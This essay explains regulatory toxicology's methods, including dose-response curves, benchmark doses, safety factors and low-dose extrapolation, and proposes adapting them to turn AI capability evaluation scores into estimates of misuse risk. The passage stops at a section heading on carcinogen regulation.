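# Using toxicology's methods to turn AI capability measurements into risk estimates

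## How toxicologists get from a measurement to a risk estimate

Government agencies use regulatory toxicology to decide how much of a substance people may eat, drink or breathe. Toxicologists start with measurements, usually on laboratory animals, and use them to estimate how much harm a given amount would do in a human population. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also take measurements, such as testing whether a model can answer expert questions about dangerous pathogens or break into a computer network. But they seldom estimate how much harm would follow if they released the model, and the field has no agreed way of doing so. Toxicologists have worked for decades on getting from measurements to estimates of harm, so their methods, and the long-running disputes about them, are an obvious place to look for help.

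### Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people confuse in ordinary speech. Hazard is the harm an agent can cause. Exposure is how much of the agent reaches whom. Risk is the chance and size of the harm that results from both.

In its consumer guide *Spilling the Beans*, the US Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 1,200 milligrams of caffeine taken quickly can cause toxic effects such as seizures. This hazard is the same whether the caffeine occurs naturally in a drink or a manufacturer adds it. Risk also depends on exposure, so it is much greater for pure caffeine powder than for coffee. Less than half a teaspoon of the powder contains 1,200 milligrams. A 12-ounce (355 ml) cup of ordinary brewed coffee contains 113 to 247 milligrams, so a coffee drinker would need about five to eleven cups in quick succession to reach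 the same dose.

The same reasoning works for whole populations. *Caffeine*, a summary by the European Food Safety Authority, reports that average adult intake ranges from 37 to 319 milligrams a day, depending on the country. Both agencies regard up to 400 milligrams a day as no cause for concern in most healthy adults, so average intake is below that level in every country surveyed. But some people consume much more caffeine than average, and people differ in sensitivity. The European figure for pregnant women is 200 milligrams a day, so a pregnant woman who consumed as much as the average adult in the highest-consuming country would be well over it.

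### The four steps of the Red Book

The standard method for turning a measurement into a risk estimate comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. It divides risk assessment into hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization, and separates all four from the policy decision about what to do. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still uses this scheme.

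In hazard identification, assessors determine whether an agent can cause a given kind of harm. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the chapter of the National Academies' Red Book that defines the steps of an assessment, lists four kinds of evidence they can use: studies of exposed people, animal experiments, short-term laboratory tests, and comparisons of the agent's molecular structure with that of known carcinogens. Human studies are the most convincing but the hardest to obtain, since the risk is often low and the disease may take years to appear. At this step, assessors judge the strength of the evidence but do not estimate how many people will fall ill.

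The sweetener aspartame shows how much such a judgement can differ from a risk estimate. *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports the conclusions of two international bodies. IARC, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", the third of its four levels, on limited evidence. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives that advises two United Nations agencies, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, the amount in 9 to 14 cans of diet drink. The two conclusions are compatible because IARC classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, so a substance in a worrying class may still pose little risk in the amounts people consume.

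Dose-response assessment estimates how the frequency or severity of an effect depends on how much of an agent someone receives. The data usually come from animals. In the cancer tests that the National Academies committee described, experimenters gave one group of rats or mice the highest dose the animals could tolerate, gave a second group half of that, and left a third group unexposed. These tests were designed to detect a hazard, so they provided only one or two points for drawing a curve. Assessors must then extend the curve from animals to people and from high doses to the much lower ones people encounter in daily life.

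The EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* describes two forms of output, depending on how the substance causes harm. If the evidence suggests that doses below some level do no harm, assessors divide a dose from the experiments by safety factors to get a daily intake unlikely to hurt anyone. If the evidence suggests there is no such level, or if the substance is a carcinogen and the evidence is too thin to tell, they draw a straight line from the lower end of the observed data to zero dose and zero effect. The steepness of this line, called the slope factor, measures the substance's potency as the added risk per unit of dose.

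Exposure assessment uses concentrations in air, water, food or consumer products, together with information on who comes into contact with them, how often and for how long. Assessors can measure exposure at the point of contact, calculate it from separate estimates of concentration and contact time, or reconstruct it afterwards from traces in the body. EFSA calculated its caffeine figures by combining caffeine levels in food and drink, largely from a British survey with 400 samples of tea and coffee, with dietary records for 66,531 people in 22 countries. Exposure depends on circumstances as well as quantities. The Red Book committee gave the example of a solvent that one person uses outdoors and another uses in a small, poorly ventilated room. The result is a numerical dose for each group of people, commonly one figure for the average person and another for someone near the 90th percentile.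 Assessors can also do this for a chemical that nobody has released yet, by estimating the exposures that a release would cause.

Risk characterization combines the previous two results. For a carcinogen without a safe level, the EPA formula is short:

Cancer risk = exposure × slope factor

In an invented example, a substance has a slope factor of 0.05 per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, and people who drink contaminated water take in 0.0002 milligrams per kilogram every day of their lives. Multiplying the two gives a lifetime risk of 0.00001, or one additional cancer per 100,000 people. If two million people drink the water, the estimate is 20 additional cases. The assessor reports this figure along with the uncertainties from every earlier step and how the risk varies between groups.

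In much of toxicology, assessors compare people's intake with a dose they judge safe, as JECFA did with the cans of diet drink, rather than estimate a probability of harm. The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing for Assessment of Environmental Agents* (2006) notes that they generally do not model the probability of harm at low doses for effects with a presumed threshold. Toxicologists can therefore provide either a probability of harm or a limit with a margin built into it, and anyone who borrows their methods has to be clear about which one they want.

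### What an AI capability evaluation produces

In most capability evaluations of AI models, evaluators run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and record a score or a pass rate. The developer may then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said that stronger safeguards are needed, and conclude that the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or might have. The last conclusion is common. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out by testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

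Like IARC's verdict on aspartame, that conclusion concerns what the agent may be able to do. It doesn't estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed with the model's help, or how many would die. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". It describes AI benchmarks as most useful as signs that a capability exists, and as poor guides to how likely or how damaging its use would be. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats capability tests as a way to assess hazards, and says that estimating the likelihood of harm also requires assessing the system's propensity to use its capabilities.

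*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, treats hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and the harmfulness of the answers as separate quantities. A model that could explain how to do something dangerous may refuse to, so a test of knowledge alone can overstate the risk. A test of refusals alone can understate it, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable instructions on the few it answers. The three measurements come in different units, so they can't meaningfully be added together.

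The scores also mostly leave out severity and exposure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 36 separate more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those have a principled justification for the levels. In the paper's rough calculations, systems with similar refusal rates differ by an order of magnitude in estimated real-world exposure. The paper recommends calibrating test results against estimates of exposure. This is close to what toxicologists do in their third and fourth steps, although the paper draws on Fermi estimation, a tradition of back-of-the-envelope calculation.

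Some developers attach numbers to risk. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, the product of its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe. The reviewers gave the framework 0% for a precisely defined methodology because they could not see how the developer arrived at those three values. Even if the developer explained them, the scores would rank hazards against one another but would not convert into deaths or dollars.

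A capability score differs from hazard identification in that it carries some information about potency, which IARC's classes do not. A model that solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks is presumably more dangerous than one that solves 40%. But nobody can tell from the score alone how much additional harm goes with each additional task solved. A short-term laboratory test for mutations may be a better comparison. Such tests are quick and cheap, and toxicologists value them for screening, but the National Academies committee held that a positive result without support from an animal study is rarely, if ever, enough to conclude that a chemical causes cancer.

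### Where current AI risk models come from

A few research groups have built risk models that lay out the steps from an actor's attempt to the resulting harm, with a numerical estimate and its uncertainty at each step. These models draw mostly on methods from nuclear safety and cybersecurity.

The precursor from nuclear safety is probabilistic risk assessment. In its landmark study, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts broke a catastrophic reactor accident down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) openly adopts this approach. Because AI has no long record of component failures, the paper has assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, rather than give it a precise probability. The precursor from cybersecurity is a family of loss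 models, of which Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best developed. An analyst using FAIR estimates how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much each loss costs, then runs many random simulations to get a distribution of total losses.

One of the two leading proposals that Jackson and colleagues review, by Malcolm Murray and others (2025), has much the same structure. It multiplies the frequency of attempts by the probability of completing the attack and the size of the harm. The modellers first use historical data to set a baseline without AI, then estimate uplift, the difference that access to an AI system makes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds on this method to argue that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, which depends on both what a model can do and how its developer releases it.

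Jackson and colleagues list five research traditions behind current work: probabilistic risk assessment, the analysis of catastrophic AI risk, cybersecurity risk quantification, Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached) and the study of intolerable-risk thresholds. Toxicology is not among them. They mention the chemical industry only for its methods of anticipating accidents at plants. The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen has drawn an analogy with environmental health, but these models did not develop from it.

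Reactor engineering, where these methods come from, studies how a system fails. In a misuse case, the AI model may work exactly as its developer built it, and the danger lies in what it does for the user. In that respect it is more like a chemical than a reactor. The inherited methods also leave a gap where a modeller has to convert a benchmark score into a probability that an attack succeeds. At present, modellers rely largely on expert elicitation for this, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists and combining them. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing reliance on elicitation as partly a way of compensating for shortcomings in the evaluations. Toxicologists make the equivalent conversion with a dose-response curve fitted to experimental data.

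### A proposed correspondence

To draw such a curve, AI researchers need counterparts for the quantities on it. The table lists one possible set, a working hypothesis to be tested in the later sections. This set does not come from the AI risk models described above.

| Toxicology | AI misuse | Reason for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Model | The agent whose effects assessors want to predict |
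| Potency | Capability | How much effect a given amount can have |
| Dose | Assistance received | How much of the agent reaches one person |
| Response | Attack success | The effect whose frequency should rise with dose |
| Exposure | Access | Who can obtain the agent, and under what conditions |

The first and last rows are the easiest to fill in. A developer knows which model it is assessing and chooses its release condition: internal use, vetted users, a public service or downloadable weights. Dose is harder because assistance from an AI model has no accepted unit comparable to the milligrams toxicologists use. Response is also complicated, because the attacker receives the dose but other people are harmed. A curve for attack success would therefore not give the number of casualties, and someone would still have to estimate how many attackers there are and how much harm each success causes.

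## From animal experiments to a dose judged safe

Toxicologists routinely produce the curve that AI researchers lack. They use it to set a reference dose, the amount of a substance that a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. JECFA's acceptable daily intake for aspartame is the same kind of number. To calculate a reference dose, an assessor chooses a dose from the experiments, called the point of departure, and divides it by safety factors that allow for the ways people may be at greater risk than the laboratory animals. Each step has an older, simpler method and a newer statistical one, and toxicologists disagree about how far the newer methods should replace the older ones.

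### The highest dose with no visible effect

In an invented study, researchers feed a chemical to rats for two years, with 50 rats in each group, and then count the animals with liver damage. Doses are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day).

| Dose (mg/kg/day) | Rats with liver damage, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 15 |
| 100 | 32 |

The traditional method compares each dosed group with the undosed controls, which had two damaged livers. Chance does not plausibly explain 15 or 32 damaged livers in a dosed group. It could easily explain six, and that difference from the controls is not statistically significant. So 10 mg/kg/day is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the study found no harmful effect. The next dose up, 30 mg/kg/day, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). If the study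 had found harm at every dose, it would have no NOAEL, and the assessor would have to start from the LOAEL. If it had found no harm at any dose, the top dose would usually serve as the NOAEL.

It is easy to mistake a NOAEL for a harmless dose. In this study, 12% of the rats at the NOAEL had damaged livers, against 4% of the controls, and nobody can tell from the data whether the difference is real. Even a group with no affected animals at all rules out less than one might think. If the true rate of an effect is *p*, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* animals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest true rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% one-sided confidence:

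*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 animals this is about 26%, and for 50 animals about 6%. To rule out an effect in one animal per 100,000, researchers would need to see no effect in about 300,000 animals. The formula requires only that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, so it also applies to an AI model that fails ten attempts at a task.

Small studies therefore tend to give higher NOAELs. Suppose the researchers had used ten rats per group and seen about the same rates, with none affected among the controls, three at 30 mg/kg/day and six at 100. With groups this small, the difference between none and three is not statistically significant. The NOAEL would now be 30, and the final reference dose would be three times as high for the same chemical. A company that wants a high limit therefore has a reason to run a weak study. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical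 Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from the UK government's expert Committee on Toxicity (COT), also raises this problem. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) reports that some NOAELs correspond to effects as large as 25%.

In 2005 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a reference dose for perchlorate, a contaminant that makes the thyroid take up less iodide, based mainly on a study of 37 adult volunteers. The lowest-dose group had only seven people. Four of them took up less iodide, but the change was not statistically significant, so the Academy treated the dose as having no effect and divided it by 10. The EPA accepted the result. Gary Ginsberg and Deborah Rice objected that the dose did have an effect, but the group was too small for it to reach statistical significance. Massachusetts later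 divided by 100 instead, which made its reference dose ten times lower.

### Fitting a curve to all the data

The NOAEL has two other weaknesses. It can only be one of the doses tested, and it uses data from only the control group and one other group. In 1984 Crump proposed an alternative that uses data from every group. The assessor chooses a small increase in the effect, called the benchmark response, and fits a curve to the data. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which the curve reaches that increase. The assessor then uses the BMD's lower confidence limit (BMDL) as the point of departure.

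One of the simplest curves for an effect that an animal either has or doesn't have is

*P*(*d*) = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − e^(−*bd*))

Here *P*(*d*) is the share of animals affected at dose *d*, *g* is the background rate and *b* measures potency. The chemical affects a share 1 − e^(−*bd*) of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy, which toxicologists call the extra risk. For a benchmark response of 10%, the BMD is −ln(0.9)/*b*, or about 0.105/*b*. The curve fits the invented rat data best when *b* is about 0.01, which gives a BMD of 10.6 mg/kg/day. But the data are also compatible with values of *b* up to about 0.013, and the highest of these gives a BMDL of about 8.2 mg/kg/day. At the NOAEL of 10 mg/kg/day, the best-fitting curve gives an extra risk of more than 9%.

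With ten rats per group, the range of plausible values for *b* would be wider and the BMDL lower. A poor study now leads to a stricter limit, which creates a much better incentive to run good studies.

The 10% is a convention. COT reports that both EFSA and the EPA use it for yes-or-no effects, partly because it is close to the smallest rise that most animal cancer tests can detect. For effects on a continuous scale, such as organ weight, EFSA's default is a 5% change, while the EPA prefers to measure the change in standard deviations of the data. EFSA supports its defaults with an analysis of many US studies, in which the BMDL was close to the NOAEL on average. For a single data set, the two could differ by up to a factor of ten, and occasionally more. Switching methods should therefore mainly change individual limits and leave the average level of protection about the same.

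Assessors usually don't know the biological mechanism well enough to say which curve is right, and several may fit about equally well. To compare them, they use the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional parameter:

AIC = −2 log(*L*) + 2*p*

*L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve and *p* is now the number of parameters. A lower AIC is better, though EFSA's guidance treats values less than two apart as equivalent. The EPA's guidance recommends picking a single curve, normally the one with the lowest AIC, as long as the acceptable curves give similar BMDLs. If they don't, the assessor may take the lowest BMDL as a precaution. Since 2017, EFSA has preferred model averaging, which combines all the plausible curves and gives more weight to those that fit better. EFSA argues that the second-best or third-best curve may well be closer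 to the truth. The EPA objects in its guidance that averages are more complicated and harder to interpret.

The agencies also disagree about curves that rise very steeply at the lowest doses. The EPA recommends that assessors normally exclude them as biologically unreasonable, whereas EFSA points to real data with that shape and warns that excluding them can make the BMDL artificially high. As a result, two competent assessors can derive different safe doses from the same experiment.

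EFSA, the EPA and JECFA all prefer the benchmark dose to the NOAEL where the data allow it. COT is more cautious, and for now recommends the benchmark dose as a complement to the NOAEL. Many existing studies put large numbers of animals into a few dose groups, which helps detect an effect but makes it hard to fit a curve, especially if the effect appears only at the top dose. Committee members also worried that assessors would run software they didn't understand, or would choose data sets that were easy to model over more informative ones. These practical problems are serious, but they come mostly from old study designs and inadequate training, and they don't make the NOAEL a better measure. COT also wants future studies to use more dose levels.

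### Dividing by 100

Whichever point of departure the assessor uses, the usual next step is to divide it by 100. With the NOAEL from the rat study:

10 mg/kg/day ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg/kg/day

For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 7 milligrams a day. Starting from the BMDL would give 0.08 mg/kg/day, or just under 6 milligrams.

Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954 to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food make one another more harmful. Martin and colleagues call the choice of number arbitrary. JECFA adopted the factor in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". Toxicologists did not settle on reading it as 10 × 10 until the 1970s and early 1980s, with one 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals and another in case some people are more sensitive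 than the average person. This reading no longer included mixtures. In 1981 an international committee on pesticide residues decided that mixtures required no change in method, on the grounds that the possible combinations were unlimited and the data scarce.

Later toxicologists divided each 10 again. Toxicokinetics is how the body handles a substance: how it absorbs it, distributes it, breaks it down and gets rid of it. Toxicodynamics is how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them. The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), run by the World Health Organization (WHO) with other UN agencies, adopted this scheme in 1994:

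| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |

The split lets an assessor replace one part with a measurement and keep the defaults for the rest. If experiments showed that rats and people handle the chemical in the example identically, the 4 would become 1, the total factor would fall to 25, and the reference dose would rise to 0.4 mg/kg/day. Measurements can also raise a factor. The defaults are less scientific than they look. Renwick, who devised the original version of the scheme, admitted that his limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for animal-to-human toxicokinetics alone. Martin and colleagues report that he chose values that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

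Assessors apply further factors when the evidence is weak. *New approach methodologies (NAMs) for the in vitro assessment of cleaning products* (2024), a workshop report, lists three that the EPA considers: one for starting from a LOAEL, one for a study that was too short, and one for gaps in the database, such as a missing study of effects on reproduction. Agencies' default factors for extrapolating from a study of a few months to a lifetime range from 2 to 10. Since 1996, US law on pesticides has provided for another factor of 10 to protect children. The Swedish and EU chemicals agencies recommend a factor of up to 10 where the studies don't properly cover effects on the young.

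The EPA's assessment of the insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how the factors accumulate. Researchers gave male rats a single dose and measured an enzyme that the nervous system depends on. Every dose inhibited it, including the lowest, 1.5 mg/kg. The EPA divided this lowest dose by 3 because it had a LOAEL instead of a NOAEL, then by 100, and arrived at a reference dose of 0.005 mg/kg for a single day's exposure. Other studies showed that fetuses and children were more sensitive, so it divided by another 10 for infants, children and breastfeeding women. The limit for these groups was 3,000 times lower than the lowest dose in the experiment.

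### How well the factors hold up

Whether 10 and 10 are good choices is partly an empirical question. Chemicals differ in how much more sensitive people are than rats, so any fixed factor will be large enough for only some of them. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) recommends thinking about default factors this way, and adds that covering the same proportion of chemicals takes a larger factor when the spread between them is uncertain.

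Much of the difference between species comes from size. Small animals have faster metabolisms and generally tolerate more of a substance per kilogram. From size alone, Martin and colleagues expect a mouse to tolerate about 7 times as much per kilogram as a person, a rat 4 times and a dog 1.4 times. These ratios are reasonably close to those for the typical chemical, so about half of all chemicals exceed them. The factor of 10 therefore leaves little room for a chemical to which people are unusually sensitive, at least when the data come from mice. One comparison covered 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. However, cancer drugs are an unusual group, and these patients were seriously ill.

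The best data on differences among people come from medicines. Renwick and Lazarus, whose work Martin and colleagues review, estimated that 162 healthy adults per million fall outside the tenfold range, compared with a commonly proposed acceptable risk of 10 per million. People who inherit a slow version of one liver enzyme would need a factor of up to 52 for the toxicokinetic part alone, instead of the default 3.2. For newborns, that default is too small for about 30% of the chemicals studied. But children are not more sensitive in general. In a summary of studies on chemically induced cancer in rodents, younger animals were more susceptible in 37% of studies and older ones in 53%.

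Some toxicologists argue that multiplying several cautious factors makes the result far too cautious, since a chemical is unlikely to be the worst case in every respect. Martin and colleagues reply that nobody chose the factors of 10 as worst cases. In the studies they review, the share of chemicals for which a combined factor of 100 is too small ranges from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending on the statistical distributions the researchers assumed. Their own estimate for rat data is 15–20%.

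Regulators have mostly kept the 100-fold factor. In its *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (2022), EFSA concluded that it had no information calling the 10 × 10 into question for that assessment. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* rejects the charge that such factors are arbitrary and argues that they are as precise as the subject permits. The charge and the defence both seem partly right. The factor began as a guess, and later research showed that it was adequate for most chemicals but too small for a sizeable minority. That research is about chemicals, so it doesn't support a 100-fold margin for anything else.

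### Do animal results repeat, and do they apply to people?

Safety factors correct a number from an animal study. They can't help much if another laboratory would have obtained a very different number, or if the animals suffer different effects than people do.

*Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) collects analyses of how often repeated animal studies agree. When animals received a chemical repeatedly over weeks or months, pairs of studies agreed on whether a given organ was affected in 69% of cases on average, with a range from 38.5% to 90%. One analysis used 2,724 studies of 563 chemicals to model the lowest dose with an effect. After accounting for known differences between the studies, the typical error was still 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of four in either direction. Rats and mice agreed on whether a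 chemical was carcinogenic 36% of the time in one analysis and 74% in another. So the point of departure is quite noisy even before anyone divides it by the standard factors, none of which is specifically for this noise.

The comparison with people relies mostly on medicines, because companies test them on animals and then give them to patients. The best-known figure comes from Olson and colleagues, who studied 150 drugs from 12 companies and 221 harmful effects in people. *Animal to human translation* (2019) reports that animal studies had shown a matching effect in 71% of cases. Non-rodents such as dogs had shown one in 63% of cases, and rodents in 43%. Because the study started from harmful effects seen in people, this figure doesn't measure how often animal studies show harm that doesn't occur in people.

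A later study of 182 drugs by the IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies, measured both kinds of error. According to *Six decades of evidence* (2026), the animal studies detected 48% of the toxicities that later appeared in people, and showed no toxicity in 84% of the cases where people had none. People had a toxicity in 43% of the cases where animals showed one, and had none in 86% of the cases where animals showed none. Together, the four figures imply that people had no toxicity in about 80% of all cases. A clean animal study therefore raised the chance of a clean human result only from 80% to 86%, while a positive one roughly doubled the chance of harm, from 20% to 43%. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, which covered 108 cancer drugs in early trials, found that a clean animal result was right only half the time.

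*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) is the largest comparison of animal and human findings so far, covering 7,565 drugs. It found 850 kinds of adverse event for which an effect in animals was significantly associated with the same effect in people. It also found large gaps in what animal tests detect. For example, psychiatric disorders made up 5.4% of the reported human effects of conventional small-molecule drugs but less than 1% of the effects in animals, perhaps because animals can't report feelings such as depression.

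Developers often abandon a drug that does badly in animals, so nobody learns whether it would have harmed people. All these studies therefore exclude such drugs, which may be the ones the animal tests got right. The studies also mostly test whether the same kind of effect occurs in animals and people, whereas a reference dose depends on how much of a substance it takes to cause the effect. Still, they give only qualified support to the assumption on which the whole procedure depends. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) describes it as the premise that effects in mammals adequately predict effects in people unless there is evidence to the contrary.

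### Putting a probability on the safe dose

If a town's drinking water gives people twice the reference dose, the mayor can't use the reference dose to estimate how many of them will fall ill or to decide whether a new treatment plant is worth the money. This is Chiu and Slob's main criticism of the reference dose in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015). Above the reference dose, an assessor can say only that harm "cannot be excluded". Some risk may also remain below it, and nobody has calculated how that risk differs between chemicals. Regulators have never defined "appreciable risk" as a number.

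Their reply is a method they developed alongside a WHO/IPCS project. It keeps the familiar steps but replaces each fixed number with a probability distribution. Someone first has to decide how large an effect matters and what share of the population may experience it. The output is the human dose at which that share would be affected, with a confidence interval:

Human dose = BMD ÷ (body-size factor × species factor × human-variation factor × study factors)

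In their example, the effect is a 5% change in the body weight of rats, and the share is 1% of people. The body-size factor is about 4.4 for a rat and a 70-kilogram person. The species factor covers species differences specific to the chemical. It centres on 1, because people are as likely to be more sensitive than expected as less, and has a 90% range from about one third to 3. For human variation, Chiu and Slob assume that sensitivity is lognormal, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The most sensitive 1% of people then react at a dose at least e^(2.33σ) times lower than the median person does. This factor is around 6, based on data from human studies, with a 90% range from about 2 to 40. The study factors aren't needed, because the rat study was long enough and otherwise adequate.

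A computer then draws a value from each distribution, does the division, and repeats this ten million times.

| Quantity | 90% interval (mg/kg/day) |
|---|---|
| Dose with the effect in rats | 5.6 to 11 |
| Dose with the effect in the median person | 0.53 to 5.5 |
| Dose with the effect in 1% of people | 0.031 to 1.4 |

The animal experiment determines the dose to within a factor of two, but the interval widens to a factor of 45 once the calculation is extended to sensitive people. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of people would be affected, an agency would use the lower end, 0.031 mg/kg/day, as its reference dose. The traditional calculation, which divides the BMDL of 5.6 by 100, gives 0.056. This is similar but somewhat too high for that level of confidence, and the traditional calculation doesn't show that. The mayor could also use the method in reverse, to estimate the share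 of people affected at the dose in the town's water.

Researchers can now do this on a large scale. EFSA's *Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods* (2024) describes a spreadsheet version, APROBA, that needs no simulation. In *Probabilistic Points of Departure and Reference Doses*, Aurisano, Jolliet and colleagues (2023) applied the WHO/IPCS method to 10,145 chemicals, most of which had no official assessment. They had to estimate the points of departure from databases of animal studies. These estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of 10 to 12, so the results are more useful for deciding which chemicals to examine first than for setting a final limit.

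Protecting all but 1% of people would still leave half a million unprotected in a country of 50 million, and most regulators would want that number to be far smaller. If only one person in 100,000 is left unprotected, the same assumptions give a human-variation factor centred on about 24, but it could plausibly be as high as 900. No study has measured people that sensitive, so the estimate depends on whether the lognormal curve is accurate in its extreme tail. The curve is also based on only 37 data sets on toxicokinetics and 26 on toxicodynamics.

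A more basic problem is that Chiu and Slob assume the effect in the animals is relevant to people. Their interval covers uncertainty about the dose at which people would suffer that effect, but not the possibility that people would suffer a different effect that the rats never showed. The record with medicines suggests that this happens fairly often.

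## The dispute over effects at low doses

Chiu and Slob's estimate for the most sensitive person in 100,000 relies on a part of the curve that nobody has measured, as do nearly all estimates of harm at low doses. An ordinary animal experiment can detect an effect in roughly one animal in ten, but regulators of carcinogens often want the dose that would give cancer to one person in a million. To get from one to the other, they have to assume a shape for the curve, which toxicologists have argued about for decades. The argument is fiercest over radiation, where the data on people are unusually good and the US government is now rewriting its rules.

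### Why direct observation rarely works

In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated how many mice an experimenter would need to detect the effect of a low dose of radiation. About 30 rem (a unit of radiation dose) of X-rays had doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 0.15 rem, close to the annual limit for the public at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that rise would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" because people can ask them in scientific terms but science cannot answer them.

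Low-dose experiments need so many animals because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a tenth of the dose produces a tenth of the effect, and the experimenter needs about a hundred times as many animals to detect it.

Studies of people have the same difficulty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed US rule, notes that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than blood cancers). The usual linear estimate is that each rem adds about 6 cancer deaths per 10,000 people. Researchers would need about six million exposed people and six million unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one rem. They would also have to follow both groups for life and make sure the groups hardly differed in smoking, diet or anything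 else that affects cancer.

One of the largest attempts to measure effects at lower doses in animals was the ED01 study, nicknamed the "megamouse" study, at the FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research in the 1970s. ED01 is the dose that causes an effect in 1% of animals. The researchers fed about 24,000 female mice different doses of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a known carcinogen, and counted liver and bladder tumours. Liver tumours increased almost linearly with dose. Bladder tumours hardly increased at the lower doses but rose steeply at the higher ones.

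The same chemical in the same mice gave different curves for the two organs. Later work found that its damage to DNA rose roughly in proportion to dose in both organs, which made the difference harder to explain. Samuel Cohen and Leon Ellwein suggested in 1990 that high doses also make bladder cells divide faster, which gives damaged DNA more opportunities to produce a tumour. If they are right, cancer risk may not rise in proportion to dose even when DNA damage does. Even with 24,000 mice, the original study could only investigate risks of around 1%, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million risk that regulators often care about.

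### The choice of curve decides the answer

Suppose an experiment finds a 10% risk at a dose of 1, in whatever units. Both of these curves fit that result:

*P* = 1 − exp(−0.105*d*)

*P* = 1 − exp(−0.105*d*²)

The first is almost a straight line at low doses, where halving the dose halves the risk. In the second, halving the dose cuts the risk to a quarter. A third possibility is a threshold, for example at a dose of 0.1, with no risk below it and a curve like the first one above it. The table compares all three.

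| Dose | Linear at low doses | Squared | Threshold at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 34% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 0 |

With 50 animals per group, researchers might be able to rule out the squared curve from the results at a dose of 2. They could not tell the linear curve from the threshold curve at these doses, because the expected numbers of affected animals differ by less than one. But if ten million people each received a dose of 0.001, the linear curve would predict about 1,000 cases, the squared curve one, and the threshold curve none.

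Rats that ate large amounts of the artificial sweetener saccharin developed bladder tumours. In 1978 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated how many additional bladder cancers Americans would get over 70 years if they kept consuming it. Its estimates ranged from fewer than one to more than a million, depending on which dose-response curve it used and how it converted rat doses into human ones.

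An AI evaluator who measures success rates of about 10% and wants to estimate much rarer successes would be in the same position. A good fit to the measured results would be little help in choosing which curve to use outside that range.

### What regulators do with a carcinogen

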